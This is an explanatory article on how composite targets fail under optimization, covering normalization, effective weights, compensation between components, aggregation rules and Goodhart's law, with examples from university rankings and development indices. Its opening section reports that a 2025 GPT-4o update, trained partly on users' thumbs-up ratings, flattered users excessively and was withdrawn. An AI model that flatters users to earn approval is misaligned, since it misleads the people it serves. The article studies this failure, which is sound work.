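# Failures from combining several metrics into one optimization target

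## What a composite target is and how optimizing one can fail

A composite target is a single number that combines several measurements, called its components, and is used to rank, reward or train. Examples include university rankings, hospital star ratings, the reward functions that engineers write for robots, and many of the scores that AI companies train their language models to raise.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because it flattered users too much. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In a post a week after the release, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that it believed the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. This is the company's early diagnosis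 of its own mistake. The added signal was still a reasonable measurement, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Five steps from measurements to a target

Every composite target involves five steps: choosing the components, normalizing them so that they can be combined, weighting each one, aggregating them into one number, and optimizing that number or rewarding other people for raising it.

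The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the first four steps for people who build indices that compare countries. Its example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001. That index has eight components. Patents per head and license income from abroad stand for the creation of technology, Internet use and technology exports for the spread of recent inventions, telephones and electricity for the spread of old ones, and years of schooling and science enrollment for human skills. Nothing else affects a country's score. A less obvious mistake in choosing components is to count an input as performance. For instance, an index of innovation performance should not credit a country for its research spending as well as for the resulting products.

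Patents per head and years of schooling have no common unit, so the second step puts them on a common scale. One common method, min-max scaling, turns a raw value m into (m − min) / (max − min), which runs from 0 for the worst country to 1 for the best. Another, the z-score, is (m − mean) / standard deviation, which gives the distance from the average in units of the typical spread. With either method, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the data. A single country with an enormous number of patents sets the top of the min-max scale and squeezes all the others towards the bottom, which is why the OECD warns that extreme values may become "unintended benchmarks". The Technology Achievement Index also uses logarithms of the telephone and electricity figures, so that each further gain counts for less. This choice is a judgment about what technology is worth to a country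 at different stages of development.

The designer next assigns a weight to each component. Experts can divide a fixed number of points among the components, pollsters can ask the public, or a statistician can derive weights from the correlations in the data. The stated weight, called the nominal weight, can differ considerably from the component's actual influence on the final score.

The fourth step is the formula. In general form,

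M = f(m₁, m₂, …, m_K)

where m₁ to m_K are the K components and f is whatever rule turns them into the composite M. The usual rule is a weighted sum,

M = w₁·n₁(m₁) + w₂·n₂(m₂) + … + w_K·n_K(m_K)

in which n_k is the normalization for component k and w_k its nominal weight. Other rules exist. A geometric mean multiplies the components instead of adding them, and a minimum sets M equal to the worst of them. The choice matters because a weighted sum lets a high value on one component make up for a low value on another, whereas a minimum does not.

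The OECD manual has no counterpart to the fifth step, since none of its ten steps, from building a theoretical framework to visualizing the results, involves trying to raise the number. The OECD regarded composites as a way to start a discussion. But governments and universities in a published ranking will want to climb it. In machine learning, the whole purpose of the composite is to be optimized, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction raises M.

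Once an optimizer pursues M, M becomes a proxy for the goal, G, which is what the optimization was meant to achieve. The optimizer picks the option with the highest M, on the assumption that its G is also high. This can fail mildly, when another available option has a higher G, or badly, when G ends up lower than it was before the optimization.

### Why people combine metrics

People use composites despite their fragility because there is usually no single good measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a school that the authorities judge half on reading and half on arithmetic. Science, art and physical education then have zero weight, whether or not anyone intended it, and the school has a reason to cut them. Adding even a crude measure of these subjects removes some of that incentive. Composites can also improve prediction. Height alone is a poor predictor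 of who will be good at basketball, and a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience is a better one.

Combining metrics also lets designers with conflicting aims compromise, because each can include the measure they care about. Manheim doubts, however, that the resulting total will represent anything coherent. He also says that conflicting components make a composite harder to game, but that the added complexity makes it harder for designers to foresee how people will game it. Adding components that share a weakness does little to prevent gaming. For example, testing six subjects instead of two does nothing to stop pupils from cheating on tests.

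The other reason is that many decisions need one number. A table with eight columns does not rank countries, and the first version of the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) listed ease of ranking among the advantages of a composite. A bonus formula has to produce a sum of money. A standard training algorithm needs a single score to determine which of two answers was better. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said it mixed signals because more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, though "each one has its quirks".

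Some statisticians would publish the indicators without combining them, because they regard any choice of weights as arbitrary. The OECD takes no side on this, but it lists as one drawback of composites that they can disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

By 2020, the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index combined scores for ten areas of business regulation into one score and ranked 190 countries by it. Many governments created or empowered agencies to work on the reforms it measured. Between the 2010 and 2020 editions, Russia rose from 120th place to 28th and India from 133rd to 63rd. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a report by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found strong movement in the indicators across ten country case studies but only tenuous links to development outcomes. The evaluators' exploratory regressions showed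 hardly any systematic relation between changes in the indicators and growth, employment or foreign investment. The evaluators also warned that adopting the indicators as a project's objectives encourages people to work on the indicators and neglect the wider reform.

The evaluators mostly blamed something other than the aggregation. In India, business groups complained that the reforms had not touched the real obstacles, which were land, labor and the bureaucracy; in Russia, Bank staff named competition policy and access to global supply chains. These were omissions at the first step, and changing the weights would not have fixed them. An 11-member review panel did recommend that the Bank drop the aggregate index and keep the report, according to tralac, a trade-law center in South Africa. The Bank canceled the whole report in 2021, not because of the aggregation but after an independent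 investigation found that senior officials had improperly influenced the results, including China's ranking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank's Doing Business Report*.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

Goodhart's law is the principle that a proxy tends to become unreliable when people optimize for it. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its most quoted form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, whose scores increasingly measure the optimization process itself once developers train on the test items or tune a model to its raters' preferences.

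Goodhart's law does not explain why the relationship between a proxy and its goal collapses under optimization. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four reasons in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked them out with simple models in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use the term "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy.

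The regressional type comes from noise. Let M = G + ε, where ε is random error. Whoever selects the highest values of M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors, so the winners will on average be less good than they look. When G and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected goal for a candidate with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ε)

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the goal and of the error. If the two are equally large, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. The very tallest basketball players, to take the everyday example, are seldom the very best. No inexact measure escapes this effect, but it is also mild, since in this model the candidate with the top score is still the best bet.

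Extremal Goodhart is a more serious failure, in which the proxy tracks the goal well enough over the observed range, but selection pushes the system out of that range. The designer may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through a stretch of data that happened to look straight. Or the relationship between the goal G and the proxy M may itself change at a threshold, so that G = M + x below it and G = M + y above it. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a fair guide to storm damage only up to that limit.

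Both of these arise when someone only selects among existing options, but the causal type requires an intervention. A measure and a goal may be correlated because they share a cause or because one influences the other through an intermediate link, and someone who intervenes at the wrong point changes the measure without changing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades does not improve learning. In a less obvious case, a planner uses wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood the wind correctly beforehand, because building the windmills changes the relationship between the measure and the goal.

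In adversarial Goodhart, the link between the metric and the goal is broken by an agent who has their own goals and knows or guesses what the metric is. In the standard example, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, though Manheim and Garrabrant rightly call the episode "supposed". An adversary still has to work through noise, extremes or causal interference, which the other three categories cover, so this category identifies who breaks the link rather than how it breaks.

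*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the goal, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful under stronger optimization. Much depends on how large the proxy's rare, extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes theoretical results on increasingly strict selection. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a top score mostly reflects real quality and optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and can then become harmful, because the highest scores increasingly belong to options that the proxy has badly misjudged.

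All of these models have one proxy and one goal. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that the use of several metrics "follows similar dynamics", but they do not pursue this. They also repeat Garrabrant's caution that there are "(at least) four" mechanisms, which leaves open whether the list is complete. A composite also requires choices that a single proxy does not. Suppose that the goal depends on several things and that each component measures one of them faithfully, even under optimization pressure, with negligible noise and no forged figures. The designer must still choose a scale, a set of weights and a rule of combination, and good components do not settle those choices. Can optimizing the composite still fail? If so, is the failure one of the four types in a more complicated setting, or a distinct kind?

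## Why a component's stated weight differs from its real influence

A component's influence on a composite score depends on its weight, on how widely its values vary, and on how they move with the other components. People usually read the weights as a statement of importance, but if a university scores its lecturers half on research and half on teaching, the ranking may follow research almost entirely. Part of the difference between weight and influence arises before anyone assigns a weight, when the designer chooses a scale.

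### What normalization does to an outlier

Besides min-max scaling and z-scores, designers can replace each raw value with its rank, counting up from the worst.

Suppose that five universities report research income, in millions, and that one of them earns far more than the rest.

| University | Research income | Min-max | Z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.00 | −0.58 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 0.02 | −0.53 | 2 |
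| C | 30 | 0.04 | −0.47 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 0.06 | −0.42 | 4 |
| E | 500 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5 |

E's income of 500 squeezes the min-max scores of the other four into the range from 0 to 0.06, so research income will hardly affect their order at any ordinary weight. If E had earned 50, those scores would have run from 0 to 0.75. Z-scores have the same problem because E's income inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between A and D from 2.1 standard deviations to 0.16. Ranks are unaffected by the outlier, but they discard the fact that E earns more than twelve times as much as D.

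None of these is the right choice in general. The OECD notes that extreme values still have a large effect on the composite when z-scores are used, and suggests that designers who don't want this could exclude the best and worst individual indicator scores. Min-max scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every country's literacy rate lies between 98% and 99%, it stretches that one percentage point over the whole range from 0 to 1.

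Index builders often treat outliers before they normalize. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises them to consider this when a component's distribution is both lopsided and heavy-tailed (absolute skewness above 2 and kurtosis above 3.5), or when its kurtosis alone exceeds 10. One treatment, winsorization, replaces an extreme value with the next highest. In the example, it would cut E's income to 40 and spread the other four over the full range, but D and E would then be tied. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's builders winsorized 23 of its 78 indicators and took logarithms of another 11.

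### How a newcomer can reverse the order of two others

All three normalizations make a score depend on the other entries in the data. Suppose three universities, P, Q and R, are ranked on research and teaching scores that are min-max scaled and weighted equally, and then a fourth university, N, enters the ranking.

| University | Research | Teaching | Composite without N | Composite with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
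| P | 10 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Q | 6 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| N | 20 | 0 | – | 0.50 |

Adding N to the ranking moves Q ahead of P, even though P's and Q's raw scores haven't changed and N ranks only third. N's research score doubles the range of that component, which halves the normalized value of each raw point. P's four-point lead in research therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.2 on the normalized scale, while Q's three-point lead in teaching is still worth 0.3. If N withdraws, P leads again.

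Z-scores produce the same reversal with these numbers. Ranks do not, since P and Q tie on ranks both with and without N, but a different newcomer could break that tie. One who comes between P and Q in research and below both in teaching would put P ahead, and one who comes between them in teaching and below both in research would put Q ahead. GRPO, a method for training language models, has a similar dependence on the comparison group because it scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt.

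Designers can prevent these reversals under min-max scaling by fixing the minimum and maximum in advance, so that a newcomer leaves everyone else's score alone. But the choice of bounds is then a hidden choice of weights. In a weighted sum, one raw point on component k adds

w_k / (max_k − min_k)

to the composite, so halving the distance between the bounds has the same effect on the value of a point as doubling the weight. The exchange rate between two components is the ratio of these quantities, and a reader who sees only the nominal weights cannot work it out.

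### Effective weight

Suppose a university scores its lecturers' research and teaching from 0 to 100 and gives each a weight of 0.5. Research scores have a standard deviation of 20, and teaching scores have a standard deviation of 5, perhaps because students rate nearly all lecturers as good. A difference of one standard deviation in research then changes a lecturer's final score by 10 points, while a difference of one standard deviation in teaching changes it by 2.5 points, even though the weights are equal.

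Write x_k for the normalized value of component k, so that the composite is M = w₁x₁ + … + w_Kx_K. The variance of M is its covariance with itself, and covariance distributes over a sum, so

Var(M) = w₁·Cov(x₁, M) + … + w_K·Cov(x_K, M)

Dividing both sides by Var(M) gives K shares that add up to 1. The share for component k is its effective weight, a measure that the psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968:

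e_k = w_k·Cov(x_k, M) / Var(M)

When the components are independent of one another, Cov(x_k, M) is just w_k·σ_k², where σ_k is the standard deviation of component k, and the formula becomes

e_k = w_k²σ_k² / (w₁²σ₁² + … + w_K²σ_K²)

For research, w²σ² is 0.25 × 400 = 100, and for teaching it is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. Research therefore accounts for about 94% of the variance in the final score (100 / 106.25), and teaching for about 6%. If the scores are normally distributed, lecturers whose total is 10 points above average will typically be 18.8 points above average in research and 1.2 points above average in teaching. To give the two components equal influence, the university would need nominal weights of 0.2 for research and 0.8 for teaching, which amounts to dividing each component by its standard deviation before weighting them equally.

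Correlation changes this. With two components, each effective weight gains a term w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂ in its numerator, where ρ is the correlation between them, and the variance of M gains the same term twice. In the university's case:

| Correlation between research and teaching | Effective weight of research | Effective weight of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% |
| 0 | 94% | 6% |
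| −0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 108% | −8% |

A negative effective weight means that lecturers who teach better tend to have lower totals, even though each point of teaching adds half a point to the score. The better teachers lose more on research than they gain on teaching. A real example is in the 2025 Global Innovation Index, where the "youth demographic dividend" indicator raises the scores of economies with young populations, mostly in Africa. Lagüera González and colleagues found that the indicator had a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index, because these economies tend to score poorly on most of the other indicators. They recommended publishing it as context instead of counting it in the index.

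Positive correlation between indicators can also give a theme more weight than the designer intended. The OECD calls this double counting. If two indicators measure the same thing with weights w₁ and w₂, that thing has a total weight of w₁ + w₂. But correlation alone does not prove that two indicators are duplicates. In an index of how ready countries were for electronic business, the share of firms that used the Internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, though they arguably measured different stages of adoption. The OECD leaves designers to judge whether indicators are duplicates, based on what the index is meant to capture.

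A low effective weight can be appropriate. If all the lecturers teach about equally well, teaching scores should have little effect on their ranking, just as a benchmark on which every leading AI model scores near the maximum should have little effect on how the models rank. The university has a problem only if the narrow spread comes from how teaching is measured, for example because students tick "good" for everyone, or if the university has promised that teaching will decide half of the ranking.

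A component's influence also depends on whether the score is used to select among existing candidates or to change them. A committee that promotes the lecturers with the highest totals will mostly pick strong researchers, as the effective weights imply. For a lecturer trying to raise her own total, the exchange rate matters instead. Another point of teaching adds as much to her total as another point of research, even if teaching scores have varied little among her colleagues so far.

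### What the weights do in published indices

Most of the evidence on real indices comes from *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), which examined six of them. The paper starts with the example of a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. She standardizes all three so that their spreads are identical, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. As a result, teaching and administration each explain about 66% of the variance in the total, while publications explain 23%.

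These percentages add up to more than 100, because the authors do not use effective weights. They object that a quantity which can be negative is not a proper share of the variance, and that it captures only straight-line relationships. Their alternative is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson described in 1905:

S_k = Var(E[M | x_k]) / Var(M)

Here E[M | x_k] is the average composite score among countries, or universities, that share a given value of component k. The more this average varies with x_k, the better you can predict M from x_k, and the closer S_k is to 1. If the average hardly varies, S_k is close to 0. S_k is the fraction by which the variance of the composite would fall, on average, if component k were held fixed. Few countries share exactly the same value of a component, so Paruolo and colleagues estimated the averages by fitting a smooth curve to the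 data. Where the relationship is a straight line, S_k equals the squared correlation between the component and the composite.

The table gives their results for the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index and two university rankings from 2008, Shanghai's Academic Ranking of World Universities and the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking. The last column rescales the correlation ratios within each index so that they add to 100%.

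| Component | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of measured importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human Development Index** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| School and university enrollment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| GDP per capita | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| **Shanghai ranking** | | | |
| Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 0.65 | 14% |
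| Staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 20% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | 0.85 | 19% |
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 0.88 | 19% |
| Articles in the main citation indexes | 20% | 0.70 | 15% |
| Performance relative to staff size | 10% | 0.76 | 17% |
| ***Times Higher Education Supplement*** | | | |
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Survey of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
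| Staff-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the Human Development Index, GDP per capita has three times the nominal weight of enrollment but about the same measured importance. The four components have pairwise correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, so countries rank in roughly the same order on each, and Paruolo and colleagues conclude that the weights are "little more than cosmetic". In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, the two opinion surveys have half of the nominal weight but about 60% of the measured importance. The staff-student ratio, meant to represent teaching, has a measured importance less than half its nominal weight.

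The correlation ratio depends on the square of the weights, so even if components were independent and had equal spread, one with twice the weight of another would have four times its measured importance. Some divergence between weight and measured importance is therefore inevitable, and according to the paper, there is no prior reason to expect a match. A high ratio also doesn't mean that raising a component would raise the score much. Enrollment has a ratio of 0.81 largely because countries with higher enrollment also tend to be richer and have longer life expectancies. If a country raised only enrollment, its overall score would rise by just a ninth of the increase in its normalized enrollment score.

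Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each component the importance the designers wanted, using squared correlations to measure importance. They found that exactly one set of weights does this for any given dataset. For the three indices in the table, that set includes negative weights, which no designer would publish because they would penalize a university or country for doing well.

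Of the indices examined, the Sustainable Society Index had the widest gap between stated weight and real influence. Two of its five parts, on the use of resources and on a "sustainable world", each had a nominal weight of two sevenths. Holding the first fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the second fixed would have removed a tenth at most. This difference arose because some of the parts were negatively correlated. The designers could have made these two parts equally important by giving them weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

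Some designers no longer use weights to express importance. Since 2012 the Global Innovation Index has used weights of 0.5 and 1.0 only to balance how much variance each indicator explains. Even so, Lagüera González and colleagues found that two indicators in the 2025 edition, foreign investment inflows and labor productivity growth, each explained less than 9% of the variation in their own section of the index.

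### How far a choice of weights can move a country

One way to test how much the weights matter to the final order is to search for the weights that favor a particular country most. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) did this for the OECD Better Life Index, which compares 36 countries on eleven dimensions such as housing, income, health and safety. Visitors to the OECD's website set their own weights for the index, from 0 to 5 for each dimension. For each country, Lorenz and colleagues used an optimization program to find the weights that put as many other countries as possible level with or below it.

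With the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first depending on the weights, and 22 could reach the top three. Poland, 26th with equal weights, came first with a weight of 4 on safety, 2 on education and zero on the other nine dimensions. Spain rose from 21st to first with weights on only health and work-life balance. Germany, 12th with equal weights, needed weights on six dimensions to come first, and then led by only about 0.01 points on a ten-point scale.

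Most of these winning weights would be hard to defend. On average they covered only about three of the eleven dimensions, which Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge contradicts the idea that a good life has many aspects. They suggest requiring a minimum weight for every dimension but did not test this, and it would probably shorten the list of possible winners. The results are therefore an upper limit on what a self-interested choice of weights can achieve. A country's scores also limit how far reweighting can raise its rank. Mexico could climb from 35th to 7th because its people report fairly high life satisfaction, but Chile, which was relatively weak on every dimension, could get no higher than 21st.

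### What sensitivity analysis can certify

A search for the most favorable weights shows how far a partisan could shift a ranking. The OECD recommends two analyses to test how much a ranking depends on reasonable design choices. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the ranks vary when those choices change, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause most of that variation.

The usual technique is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst lists the debatable choices, such as which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, how to normalize, what weights to use and how to aggregate. For each one, the analyst specifies a range or set of plausible alternatives. A computer picks one option at random for every choice, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times. Each country ends up with a distribution of ranks instead of a single rank.

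In their audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index, Lagüera González and colleagues ran 5,000 such simulations. They varied the weights of the five input sections between 10% and 30% and those of the two output sections between 40% and 60%, compared three ways of handling missing data, and tried averages that penalize uneven performance. For 85 of the 139 economies, 90% of the simulated ranks fell within an interval less than ten places wide. For seven, the interval was more than twenty places wide, including 33 places for Brunei, which officially ranked 88th. Before 2017, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than twenty places. The auditors credit the improvement to a rule that excludes economies with too much missing data.

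An audit like this can show that a difference of three places means little, or that Brunei's rank means almost nothing. But its intervals cover only the choices that the auditors varied, within the ranges they considered plausible. For example, the simulations for the Global Innovation Index did not vary the normalization. The intervals also can't show whether the index omits something important, because all 5,000 runs would omit it too. The OECD says that robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite, because that depends on a sound theory of what the index should measure.

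The simulations also cannot show how countries would change their behavior to climb the ranking if the composite became a target, because they only recalculate the ranking from existing data.

### Rankings that hold up under reweighting

The same countries often come top and bottom of a composite index whatever its weights are, so defenders of composites often reply that arguments about weights are overblown. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, using six categories with weights of 15% or 20%. The United Kingdom and the European Union came top, and Russia and Turkey came bottom, under every set of weights Rost tried. With equal weights, the ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the original. When two categories had weights of 30% each and the other four had 10% each, the correlation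 was still 0.957, although ten jurisdictions moved to a different readiness tier.

This preliminary index is one author's work, and language models produced its initial scores, so it is weak evidence about the countries themselves. But it illustrates why changing the weights often has little effect on a ranking. All six categories are positively correlated, and a single underlying factor accounts for 71% of their variance. A country that does well in one category tends to do well in the others, so, as with the Human Development Index, changing which category counts most barely changes the ranking.

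This stability does not show whether the stated weights describe each category's influence. Rost gave professional readiness a weight of 20% and the research environment only 15%, but the standard deviations of their scores were 5.4 and 15.1 points. Ignoring correlations, the research environment therefore contributes more than four times as much variance. Stability under reweighting also does not rule out large errors in the scores. When Rost repeated the scoring, the Netherlands, officially 19th, received totals from 30.4 to 50.3, and the highest would have put it above the United Kingdom.

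The defence also assumes that the category scores will stay correlated. If a country improves in only one category, the choice of weights matters a great deal. Suppose a government funds consciousness research purely to improve its position, and raises its research score by 20 points while its other scores stay the same. Its overall score rises by 3 points at Rost's weight of 15%, and by 6 points at the 30% he tried as an alternative.

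## When a high score on one component offsets a low score on another

Every composite formula settles how much of one component makes up for the loss of one unit of another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, define this exchange rate with a pair of countries. Country b has the same values as country a on all components but two. It scores one unit less than a on component j and S units more on component r, and the two composites come out equal. S is then the exchange rate between j and r at a's position. For small changes it equals the ratio of two slopes:

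S_jr = (∂M/∂x_j) / (∂M/∂x_r)

In a weighted sum the slopes are the weights, so the exchange rate is w_j / w_r for every country, whatever its scores. If teaching has twice the weight of research, two extra points of research make up for one lost point of teaching, whether a lecturer's teaching score falls from 90 to 89 or from 10 to 9. Munda and Nardo point out that in a sustainability index that adds up its components, enough economic growth can offset any amount of environmental destruction.

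### Why a weight in a sum is a price

Designers usually give larger weights to the components they consider more important. Munda and Nardo argue that this is a mistake in a weighted sum, because the weights there determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, and that exchange rate, unlike importance, depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the government of a country with a million people would accept a one-point fall in the percentage of protected species in return for €100 million of GDP. If the index measures GDP in euros, the weight on species must be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the index uses GDP per person, the same trade is €100 per person, so the ratio must be 100, even though nature matters just as much to the government as before.

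Normalization doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of bounds also changes how much of one component offsets a loss in another. In Munda and Nardo's example, the index divides each country's figure by the leader's, but the weight ratio still has to triple to keep the same trade-off after a switch from total GDP to GDP per person. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting weights in multidimensional indices of well-being and deprivation*, likewise treat the trade-offs as depending jointly on the weights, the transformation of the data and the aggregation rule.

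The consistent way to set weights for a sum is to ask for the exchange rates directly. A university committee might decide that a gain of 5 points in teaching exactly makes up for a loss of 10 points in research. Then 5·w_teaching = 10·w_research, and since the weights add up to 1, teaching gets two thirds and research one third. An index with K components needs K − 1 such judgments. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than asking people what they consider important, and suspect that few designers do it for that reason. They advise designers who want weights to express importance to replace the sum with rules that compare countries in pairs and ignore the size of the gaps between them.

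### Two profiles under several rules

Suppose two options are scored on three equally weighted components, with A = (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). A is excellent on two components and very poor on the third, while B is mediocre on all three.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.633 | 0.600 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.433 | 0.600 | B |
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.600 | B |
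| Mean with Mazziotta-Pareto penalty | 0.409 | 0.600 | B |
| Outranking, no veto | ahead on 2 of 3 | ahead on 1 of 3 | A |
| Outranking, with veto | blocked | too little support | neither |

The first three rules belong to one family, the power means. With weights that add up to 1, the formula is

M_p = (w₁x₁^p + … + w_Kx_K^p)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, the limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, and the limit as p approaches minus infinity is the minimum. The exchange rate is now (w_j / w_r)·(x_r / x_j)^(1 − p), so it depends on the option's scores. At A, offsetting a small loss on the third component takes an equal gain on the first under the arithmetic mean and a gain nine times as large under the geometric mean. Under the minimum, no gain on the first can offset it. A and B tie at p ≈ 0.8, so in this case a slight move away from the arithmetic mean reverses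 their order.

The geometric mean still allows compensation, but it is proportional, so doubling one component offsets halving another. The maximum score limits this compensation. If the third component is 0.1, perfect scores on the other two raise A to only 0.464.

Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto instead subtract a penalty for unevenness from the arithmetic mean. The penalty is the standard deviation of an option's component scores multiplied by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For A this is 0.377 × 0.595 = 0.225, and for B it is zero. The size of the penalty depends on where the scale starts. If the same scores were on a scale from 70 to 130 instead of 0 to 1, B would win by much less, 106 to 103.3.

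Outranking methods such as ELECTRE and PROMETHEE compare options in pairs. The simplest version adds up the weights of the components on which each option is ahead. A leads on two of the three, so it wins, and it would still win with scores of (0.61, 0.61, 0). Ignoring the size of the gaps prevents a large lead on one component from outweighing several small deficits, but it also means that a very low score counts as only one loss. A veto threshold limits how large a deficit can be ignored. If no option may outrank another that it trails by more than 0.4 on any component, A's deficit of 0.5 prevents it from outranking B. B leads on only one component, so the method may leave the two unranked. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle. With (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

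Designers can also report an interval instead of a single score. *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) proposes one whose lower end allows no compensation between dimensions and whose upper end allows full compensation. With the minimum as the lower end and the mean as the upper end, A would get 0.1 to 0.633 and B would get 0.6 at both ends. Readers can see imbalance in the width of the interval, but someone who needs a ranking still has to decide which end to use.

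*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, July 2026) compares 13 aggregation methods on the same data, which consists of scores for ten invented countries on carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income. Country I had perfect environmental scores and zero on everything else. It came last under the arithmetic mean but fifth under PROMETHEE, because the two environmental components had half the weight and there was no veto. Country C had zero on both environmental components and a high income. A method that derives weights from the correlations in the data ranked it first, because those weights were negative for the environmental components. Another method, with an environmental veto, excluded it.

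The paper concludes that compensatory methods let C's income make up for its environmental record. Its results give this little support, since C came 8th of ten under the arithmetic mean and 9th under the minimum. The published ranks for those two rules have a correlation of about 0.88, higher than the 0.75 the paper reports. Because the data were built to include extreme trade-offs, they can show that aggregation rules disagree about countries with very uneven scores, but not how often real countries have scores that uneven.

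### When adding is the right rule

None of this makes B better than A. Someone who would gladly give up 0.5 on the third component for 0.3 on each of the others should choose A, and the arithmetic mean represents that preference correctly. The general condition for adding is preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treat at length in their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. It requires that preferences among levels of any group of components stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the remaining ones. With at least three components that all matter, and preferences without sudden jumps, the condition guarantees that some additive formula fits:

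M = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_K(x_K)

Each v_k can be a curve, but a plain weighted sum requires every v_k to be a straight line, so that the tenth point on a component is worth as much as the first. The geometric mean satisfies the general condition because its logarithm is a sum of logarithms. A designer who prefers balanced options like B may therefore only need to transform the components before adding them.

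In other cases no transformation helps. Suppose a health ministry scores vaccination programs on doses, nurses and refrigeration. Where refrigeration is reliable, the ministry prefers a program with many doses and few nurses to one with few doses and many nurses. Where refrigeration is poor, doses spoil, so it prefers the program with more nurses. An additive formula can't represent both preferences. The refrigeration term is the same for both programs in each comparison, so it cancels out, and the doses and nurses terms that remain rank the programs the same way both times. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero consider preferential independence, the condition this example violates, very hard to achieve in practice, but most composites add their components anyway.

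### Options that no weights can select

A designer who dislikes the option a weighted sum selects will usually try different weights, but sometimes no weights will select an acceptable one. Suppose a company compares five designs for an electric bicycle, each scored from 0 to 10 on range and lightness.

| Design (range, lightness) | Range weighted 0.3 | Range weighted 0.5 | Range weighted 0.7 | Minimum |
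|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3.0 | 5.0 | **7.0** | 0 |
| (7, 2) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |
| (2, 7) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| (0, 10) | **7.0** | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

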